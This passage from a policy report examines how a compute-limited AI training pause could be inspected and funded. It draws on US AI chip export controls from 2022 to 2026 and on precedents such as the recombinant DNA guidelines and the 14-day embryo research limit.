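The existing AI bodies are larger than the convention's support unit, but governments did not design any of them to police a halt. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, some of whom work on research and industrial policy. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its listed powers over these models do not include entering a data centre while a model is in training.

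Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require testing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the national standards agency and also works through voluntary agreements. Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024.

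Ansari found that European, American and British officials all rely on computation figures that developers report themselves. None of these governments has an independent technical way to check the figures or find undeclared runs.

A company with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum European fine of €600 million. If it estimates a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined in full, its expected penalty under Becker's relation is €150 million, and it gains by training a forbidden model that would bring in more. California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which may be enough to deter a company from skipping a report but would not deter it from training a valuable model, even if detection were certain.

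### What a pause would have to check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, sets out a monitoring system in detail. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for every run between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor lawful runs as well as search for unlawful ones.

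The system starts with a register of chips. New chips are the easier part, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may appear in no records, that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that some would refuse to let rivals' inspectors into military data centres. (The next section deals with the resources of the American agency that controls chip exports.)

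Governments would then gather all but the smallest clusters into data centres that inspectors can visit, and check what the chips are doing. Electricity use reveals a large cluster but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Software that looks at power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool it. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide use.

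If states do not trust any of these methods, Barnett's last resort is to disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. This would be easy to verify, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

A pause is harder to police than tax because inspectors have to arrive before the training run ends. A tax auditor can recover money three years later, but nobody can reliably undo the training of a dangerous model. Suppose a forbidden run lasts 100 days, inspectors come at random moments, and they always recognise the run when they see it. If they visit every 30 days on average, they catch 96% of such runs, and halving the number of visits lowers this only to 81%. If they visit every 200 days on average, they catch 39%, and halving the number of visits lowers this to 22%.

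### Would a small staff be enough?

Enforcing a pause may not require an agency as large as a tax authority, because large training runs are few and easy to spot. A small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and only a few companies can afford the biggest runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 1,300 nuclear sites with roughly 280 inspectors. If 100 data centres had enough chips for a forbidden run, monthly three-day visits by pairs of inspectors would take 7,200 working days a year, or about 36 people working 200 days each.

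How easy a run is to spot depends on the cap. The table shows estimates of what a 100-day run needs. They assume that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, averages 40% of that speed, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A cluster that draws 40 megawatts uses as much electricity as a small town, so the grid operator will know about it. One that draws 0.4 megawatts could sit in an ordinary office building. If 5,000 sites had enough chips for a run on the smaller cluster, visiting them on the same schedule would take 1,800 inspectors. Newer chips each do more work, so a run of a given size needs a smaller cluster.

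A few dozen inspectors with good access could plausibly enforce a cap of 10^26, at least against companies that keep their chips in known places, but they could not enforce a cap of 10^24 by visits alone. If a 10^26 cap were cut 27-fold over three years to keep pace with drift at g = 3, the smallest cluster worth inspecting would shrink from 29,000 chips to about 1,100. The number of sites to inspect would grow each year, so a flat budget would cover a smaller share of them even if nobody wanted to weaken the pause.

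A small office is also easily weakened when people leave. If it has ten people who can read a training log and AI companies hire three of them, it loses nearly a third of its capacity with no change in its budget.

### Paying for inspectors after attention fades

Lawmakers usually vote money for enforcement soon after a scandal or a scare. Congress gave the American tax agency $80 billion to last until 2031 but has since cancelled $53.4 billion of it, according to CBPP's *Senate Appropriators Should Reject IRS Cuts That Would Further Weaken Customer Service*, a think tank's argument against further cuts. Congress also froze the agency's regular budget from 2022 to 2025 and then cut it by 12%. For 2027 the administration proposed cutting enforcement funding by another 18%, and a House bill proposed a deeper cut, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*.

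These cuts hit an agency that brings in several dollars for every dollar it spends on enforcement, by the estimates CBPP cites. An AI inspectorate would raise little money beyond occasional fines. If the pause worked, its inspectors would report year after year that they had found no violations, and a finance minister could reasonably ask why they were needed.

Industry fees would keep a pause authority's funding out of the annual budget fight. The American nuclear regulator recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, and a pause authority could charge data centres by the chip. But the companies paying the fees would then have a reason to campaign for fewer inspections. An international body would depend on its members' dues, and any state that disliked the inspections could pay late.

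Restoring the money later would not bring the inspectors back straight away. CBPP notes that rebuilding the expertise needed for complex audits can take years. A developer could finish a forbidden training run in about three months.

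## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

American rules on selling AI chips to China are the closest existing test of how a numerical limit on AI computation holds up. Under these export controls, a company needs a licence to send a listed product to a listed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. The numerical limits apply to chips, not to training runs. Since October 2022 the controls have undergone every kind of erosion described so far, though officials have also tightened them several times.

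### The thresholds of October 2022

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached two thresholds at once. The first was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. The second was a processing performance score of 4,800. BIS calculated this score by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which prevents a seller from choosing whichever number format makes the chip look slow. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

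The thresholds were just low enough to cover an existing chip, the A100, which scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had been selling it since 2020.

BIS reviewed most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. It said China was using such chips to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead over its rivals as possible, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough.

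### Chips made to fit the rule

The rule covered only chips that met its thresholds for both processing performance and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Both chips kept the processing performance of the originals and could legally be sold in China without a licence.

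This was drift, and the restricted company itself produced the change within about a month.

The slower links made large training runs less efficient but still practical. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers wrote low-level code to make up for the slow links. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training.

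### The new measurements of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds that determined which AI chips needed an export licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the agency dropped link speed, the measurement Nvidia had designed its China chips around. A chip now required a licence if it had a performance score of 4,800 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said it needed the change because chips below the old thresholds were still useful for training AI with military applications.

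BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The legal alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. A second, lower category covered data centre chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

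The table applies the rules to six Nvidia chips. The processing scores follow from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
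| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 rule also covered more countries, and it applied to companies with a parent based in China, wherever those companies operated. An exemption let sellers ship chips in the lower category, and gaming chips that scored 4,800 or more, after notifying BIS and giving it time to object.

BIS could close the gap in eleven months because it didn't need a vote. The export control statute also exempts most of its decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from most court review. But BIS couldn't recall the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought in the meantime. When some companies asked for longer notice of new rules, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. If a government announced a compute cap in advance, developers would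 likewise start their largest runs before the deadline.

### The H20

Nvidia's next China chip, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1% under the 2,400 threshold, and its density was about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. BIS no longer measured link speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second. Neither rule counted memory speed, and the H20 read its memory faster than the H100 did. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was competitive with the H100 for inference despite having about 15% of its processing score. The 2023 rule therefore weakened both because Nvidia designed a chip to fall just under its thresholds and because developers were shifting computation towards inference, where processing score and density were poor measures of a chip's performance.

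In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

The government kept the licence requirement but stopped refusing licences. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant them, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed to the same share for a similar chip. This was relief by waiver, though unusually the government took a share of the revenue. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the statute forbids BIS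 to charge fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Weeks later Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation to put it into effect.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales, saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that its developers would stay dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, which makes competing chips. Twenty security experts and former officials objected in an open letter that the H20 was powerful for inference and that inference was becoming central to AI progress.

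The licences had almost no commercial effect. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. Before April, Nvidia could sell the H20 to Chinese companies without a licence, whereas after August it needed one and owed a share of the price. The reversal therefore left the rule roughly where it had been in March, though slightly stricter on paper.

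### The H200 and case-by-case review

The H200 decision went much further. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

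The rule capped the processing score at 21,000 and added a limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X, which the government also meant to allow, scores about 20,900. BIS chose these limits to allow chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 Nvidia had designed chips to comply with the limits BIS set.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists several conditions that applicants had to meet. Sales could not take production capacity away from American customers, the Chinese buyer needed procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Shipments to China also could not exceed half of what American customers received, so higher shipments to American customers raise the limit for China.

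The testing requirement also solved the legal problem with the H20 payment. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them through an American laboratory meant importing them first, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the presumption of denial still applied to anyone shipping the same chips to China from another country.

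Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. He had a case, because the H200 was no longer among Nvidia's best chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it was two generations behind them by late 2026, and that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell the newer Blackwell chips. But Kessler's argument works only if the controls exist to keep China some distance behind, an aim Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

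Members of both parties in Congress objected. A week after the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales.

BIS must by law keep licensing information confidential unless it decides that release is in the national interest, so the evidence of what happened to the applications comes from testimony, leaks and Nvidia's accounts. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If so, the review may have been looser in practice than the published conditions suggest.

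### Few deliveries, for Chinese reasons

On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The number of licensed buyers was growing at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Washington eventually approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

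Beijing was also holding back deliveries, so Kessler's figure does not by itself show that the American rule was still working. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and required its own import licences. The first chips under those licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

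In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips in Hong Kong had already cleared US export controls. If Beijing let them in, they could enter the mainland without further US approval.

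Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but the reported 600,000 H200s would cost at least $15 billion at the $25,000 or more per chip reported in the press. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

Even the smaller deliveries matter for training. Under the assumptions used earlier for inspections (10^15 operations per second per chip, at 40% of full speed), a company with 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

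On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. She gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, had left the company the week before. In early December the more lenient review policy was still in force, but Nvidia was not using it.

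### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time on them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre and sending its work over the internet. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the user received no product, software or technology. Nobody was training large AI models in rented data centres when BIS first gave that advice, but as the practice became common, the same interpretation excluded more and more of the activity that the controls were meant to stop, so this too was drift.

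BIS closed part of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for covered chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million points of combined processing score to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted destinations. The limit applies to one data centre or several that share work, and can cover chips installed years ago if their owner starts serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

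The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that twelve million points equal about 750 H100s or H200s. On the earlier assumptions, 750 chips could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so the threshold allows training runs that MIRI's draft would forbid. Customers may also stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of many unconnected data centres, much as Nvidia designed the A800 to stay within the 2022 limits.

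The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on, but it exempts most sales to American companies there. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes two further openings. BIS will review data centres' applications case by case, and a "narrow exclusion" covers systems that recommend products or videos, provided they don't generate content. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

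The bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that the rules would not reduce total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If the forecast is roughly right, sales to foreign data centres affected by the rules were several times larger than licensed sales to China, which peaked at under $10 billion a year. The comparison is loose because the forecast also covers customers with no connection to China.

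BIS's authority for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

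The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which then stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

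### Inspectors, smugglers and prosecutions

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in both 2024 and 2025, and fewer than 600 staff to oversee exports of everything from machine tools to chemicals. One officer checked chip shipments across all of Southeast Asia. Congress raised the budget by roughly 23% for 2026, to about $235 million.

The staff shortage made the controls stricter for companies that applied for licences and looser for smugglers. Goods that need a licence can't legally be exported until BIS approves the application, and in August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck there. Smugglers export without a licence, so a shortage of enforcement staff makes them less likely to be caught.

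Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers had to infer the total from known cases without knowing how many had gone undetected. The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction. At the street price of about $490,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 16,000 chips, or an annual rate of 65,000. This is probably a minimum, because it is based on sales the newspaper could document.

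At the median estimate of 140,000 chips, smuggling added about as much computing power in China as expected sales of the H20. In 2024 analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there that year, with a combined processing score of 2.4 billion. The smuggled chips had a combined score of 2.2 billion if they were as powerful as the H100. At the low end of the range, they added less than a tenth of that.

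Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, and the company has argued that building data centres from smuggled chips makes no economic sense because it services and repairs only authorised products. Buyers were nevertheless paying about 50% more than the American price.

Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In one in Texas, they said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They made the case public on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump announced legal H200 sales to China. *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the hardware services company Introl, stresses this coincidence. Permission to sell the H200 might reduce smuggling because some buyers would no longer need smugglers, in which case compliance would improve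 while the same chips still reached China.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the defendants put dummy servers in a warehouse to deceive inspectors. If this is true, inspectors checking a compute limit would have to test machines as well as count them.

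### Which changes were erosion

The table gives the route and effect of each main change, and whether it counts as erosion.

| Change | Route | Effect | Erosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, from November 2022 | Drift | Looser | Yes, until October 2023 |
| New measurements, October 2023 | Displacement | Tighter | No |
| H20 on sale, early 2024 to April 2025 | Drift | Looser | Yes |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Layering | Tighter | No |
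| H20 licences, from summer 2025 | Waivers | Back to roughly the March 2025 level | Yes, measured from April 2025 |
| H200 review policy, January 2026 | Displacement of the review policy, then waivers | Looser | Not the policy change itself |
| Renting chips abroad, until November 2026 | Drift | Looser | Yes |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Layering | Tighter | No |
| Smuggling | Weak enforcement | Looser | Only if it grew |

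The table omits the Diffusion Rule because the rule never stopped anything, so it had no effect to lose. Even so, someone reading the regulations in early 2026 would have thought that the United States controlled exports of the largest AI models.

The H200 decision is the hardest to classify. The chip still needs a licence, so the restriction formally survives and the change could count as erosion by waiver. But the change was made openly: the president announced it, BIS published new, dated text, and opponents in Congress knew exactly what to attack. It resembles the EU's open postponement of its high-risk duties more than it does the refinery exemptions. If staff approved applications that did not meet the published conditions, that would be erosion, but this is difficult to find out because the records are confidential.

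Drift was the most frequent form of erosion. BIS corrected it each time, but took longer as the gaps became harder to define. BIS needed about eleven months to restrict the A800, a little over a year to restrict the H20, and four years from the first controls to address rented chips. Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought and the models they had trained before each correction.

The largest loosening in law happened openly. In Hacker's account, opponents weaken a policy quietly when they cannot change it formally. Nvidia did not need to work quietly, because BIS could change the policy without Congress and Nvidia had only to persuade the president. BIS had also been able to tighten the rules in 2023 and 2026 without Congress. The strictness of the chip controls has therefore risen and fallen with the views of whoever held office, and the refinery waivers followed a similar pattern.

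### Two differences from a pause

Export controls bind sellers, while a pause set by a compute limit would bind developers, whose conduct is harder to see from outside. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors, so the public learned about the $2.4 billion in licensed sales even though the licences were secret. A company that trains a model over the limit has no sales of that model to report until it is finished, and none at all if it keeps the model for its own use. Developers would also have more reason than Nvidia to look for a way round the rules. China brought in about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, and Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere when sales there stopped, but a developer could not sell a forbidden training run to someone else.

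The controls also target one foreign country, China, which some politicians in both American parties want to hold back. This helps explain why the rules were tightened. American AI companies gain when scarce chips stay at home. A domestic pause would restrict those companies, and people who now lobby for strict controls on China might lobby against it. Nvidia's best argument for loosening the controls was that China could respond to them by building up Huawei. Developers in a country that paused alone would likewise argue that the pause helped foreign competitors. If the pause covered every country able to train models above the compute limit, they could make that argument only by claiming that one of those countries was cheating.

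## Relaxation that evidence justifies, and how to tell it from erosion

The definition of erosion leaves open whether a restriction's loss of effect was a mistake. Governments often restrict a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. If the danger turns out to be small, a rule that never loosens does harm, and an observer who counts every relaxation as erosion will mistake a response to new evidence for a failure to maintain the rule.

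An experiment might bring society 1 unit of benefit but risk an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm. If experts put the chance of an accident at 1%, the expected harm is 10 units and a ban makes sense. If later tests bring the estimate down to one in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.1 units, and the ban gives up a benefit ten times the expected harm it prevents.

We should expect new evidence to justify loosening rules more often than tightening them. Governments tend to restrict the technologies that look most dangerous early on, and some of those look dangerous only because the first estimates were too high. Better measurements will, on average, lower those estimates. A long run of relaxations could therefore come from better evidence or from a regulator captured by industry, and the run alone doesn't show which.

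### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and usually inserted it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, some of them worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and ones that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, and no law backed the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium.

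About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and voted to replace the moratorium with a scale of precautions. The precautions combined secure laboratories with weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The scientists had to match each precaution to an imagined hazard, because nobody had measured any. In June 1976 the NIH turned the scheme into guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory security and banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins. The guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

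The guidelines contained no procedure for changing them. Donald Fredrickson, who was the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. The drafters were mostly molecular biologists, and he regrets that they had not consulted more experts on infection. Such experts knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the weak laboratory strain of *E. coli* in general use, could start an epidemic. Several of them met at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review what was known.

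In the most direct test, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. An opponent sued to stop the experiment and lost in March 1978. The results, published in 1979, showed that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. In his memoir, Fredrickson calls it a paradox that the Asilomar rules hindered the work needed to find out how large the risks were. An AI pause with no exemption for large safety experiments could likewise hinder the work needed to measure AI's risks.

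### How the guidelines loosened

| Date | Change | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments, lowered precautions for others, added a procedure for revision | Falmouth and other expert reviews, two public hearings |
| January 1980 | Lowered precautions for many K-12 experiments, most of which now needed only local notification | Reviews of K-12, after the polyoma results |
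| November 1980 | Lowered precautions further and cut notification again | Mostly accumulated experience |
| July 1981 | Exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts | A request from local biosafety committees |
| April 1982 | Simplified the rest but kept it mandatory | A working group's review of the risks |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so the changes of 1980 and 1981 freed most of the field. The later steps seem to have rested more on years of uneventful use than on new experiments.

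An advisory committee recommended each change, and the NIH's director decided whether to adopt it. From 1979 the NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in open session. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also took over appointments to the committee and added 14 members, six of them from outside biology.

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped write Berg's letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The NIH also continued to enforce the rules. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried the technique on two patients without permission in 1980, it penalised him by restricting his grants. In terms of the formula, officials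 deliberately narrowed coverage (c) while they tried to keep compliance (p) high.

Critics objected from both sides. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued in 1977 to halt all recombinant research, while Maxine Singer, an organiser of the Asilomar conference, complained in 1979 that the NIH was relaxing too slowly. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon pointed out in *Nature* that some of the polyoma constructs had infected mice after injection.

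The historian Susan Wright made a more damaging criticism in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that the Falmouth discussion had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, leaving out the risks to laboratory workers and the risks from other organisms. Scientists publicised the reassuring answer while lobbying against bills to regulate their work. Members of Congress introduced twelve such bills in 1977 and 1978, and none reached the floor.

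Later experience supported the relaxations. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique dangers and that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. But nobody could know that in 1979, so the outcome cannot show whether officials had good reasons at the time.

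### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbids research on a human embryo beyond 14 days after fertilisation, or after the primitive streak (the first visible sign of the body's main axis) appears, if that is sooner. Many other countries adopted the same limit. For decades it stopped almost nothing, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. The National Catholic Register's *Bioethicists Deplore Relaxation of 14-Day Limit on Human Embryo Research* quotes David Albert Jones, a Catholic bioethicist, comparing it to "a speed limit that no car could physically achieve". In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, and scientists soon began asking for a longer limit.

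On 26 May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed the culture of human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. Scientific American reported that the society set no new limit and recommended case-by-case review. The new guidelines required such work to have broad public support and to comply with local law. The society's guidelines influence journals and funders but are not legally binding, according to Courthouse News, so the statutory limits in Britain and Australia did not change. The change mattered most in countries without such a law.

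The case for relaxing the 14-day limit on embryo research rested on what scientists expected to learn. Lovell-Badge, who had chaired the panel that revised the guidelines, argued in *The 14-day rule* (2022) that the embryo proper starts to develop only after day 14, and that earlier events are hard to interpret unless scientists can see what follows. He also acknowledged that much about days 7 to 13 was still unknown and that animal embryos or models might be adequate substitutes.

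An essay published by the Royal Society of Canada objected that the International Society for Stem Cell Research had dropped the limit before the public debate it called for, and that a debate could just as well consider a shorter limit. In *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes*, the Center for Genetics and Society suspected that the remaining prohibitions would go the same way. The 2021 revision also tightened some rules, adding a ban on placing human-animal embryos in the womb of a woman or an ape, according to The Conversation's *New global guidelines for stem cell research aim to drive discussions*.

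British law has not changed so far. The regulator wants Parliament to extend the limit to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, has since consulted the public, including at a summit of more than 100 citizens. On 3 December 2026 the council's *Public dialogue* page still described the future of the limit as open.

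The Netherlands loosened a related rule on 10 November 2026, when its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously, they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the law keeps the 14-day limit. A national committee will have to judge each project, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026).

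Scientists can also avoid the limit by using embryo models, which are structures now grown from stem cells that resemble early embryos. British law does not cover them. Australia's regulator treats some of them as embryos, which the Nuffield Council says has effectively halted the research there. The council wants British law to state that models and embryos are different, and to ban placing a model in a womb. If models become very close to real embryos, the old rule will drift, stopping less and less of what it was meant to stop. A University of Sydney team tested four leading methods and found that none yet fully reproduced a natural embryo, according to Cadena 3's *Modelos de embriones humanos cultivados en laboratorio presentan sorpresas en su desarrollo*.

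### Escape clauses

A rule may also need to loosen to keep its members from leaving, even when there is no new evidence. In "The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions" (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled two countries that agree to keep trade barriers low. Each government sometimes faces sudden domestic pressure to protect an industry, and the other cannot observe how strong that pressure is. A strict agreement breaks when the pressure gets high enough. An escape clause lets a government suspend its obligations for a while, accepting a penalty agreed beforehand, and then return.

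A made-up example shows why the cost matters. Suppose a government values continued cooperation at 8, while cheating gains it 3 in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis year. Without a clause, it complies in ordinary years and wrecks the agreement in the first crisis.

| Cost of using the clause | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Complies | Uses the clause and stays |
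| 9 | Complies | Quits, because leaving costs only 8 |

A penalty of 5 separates real emergencies from pretended ones without anyone having to inspect a government's motives. Rosendorff and Milner add that governments accept the penalty voluntarily to stay in the agreement, so the institution's main job is to confirm that they have done so. They also expect states to join more readily, because a bad bargain will not bind them in every circumstance.

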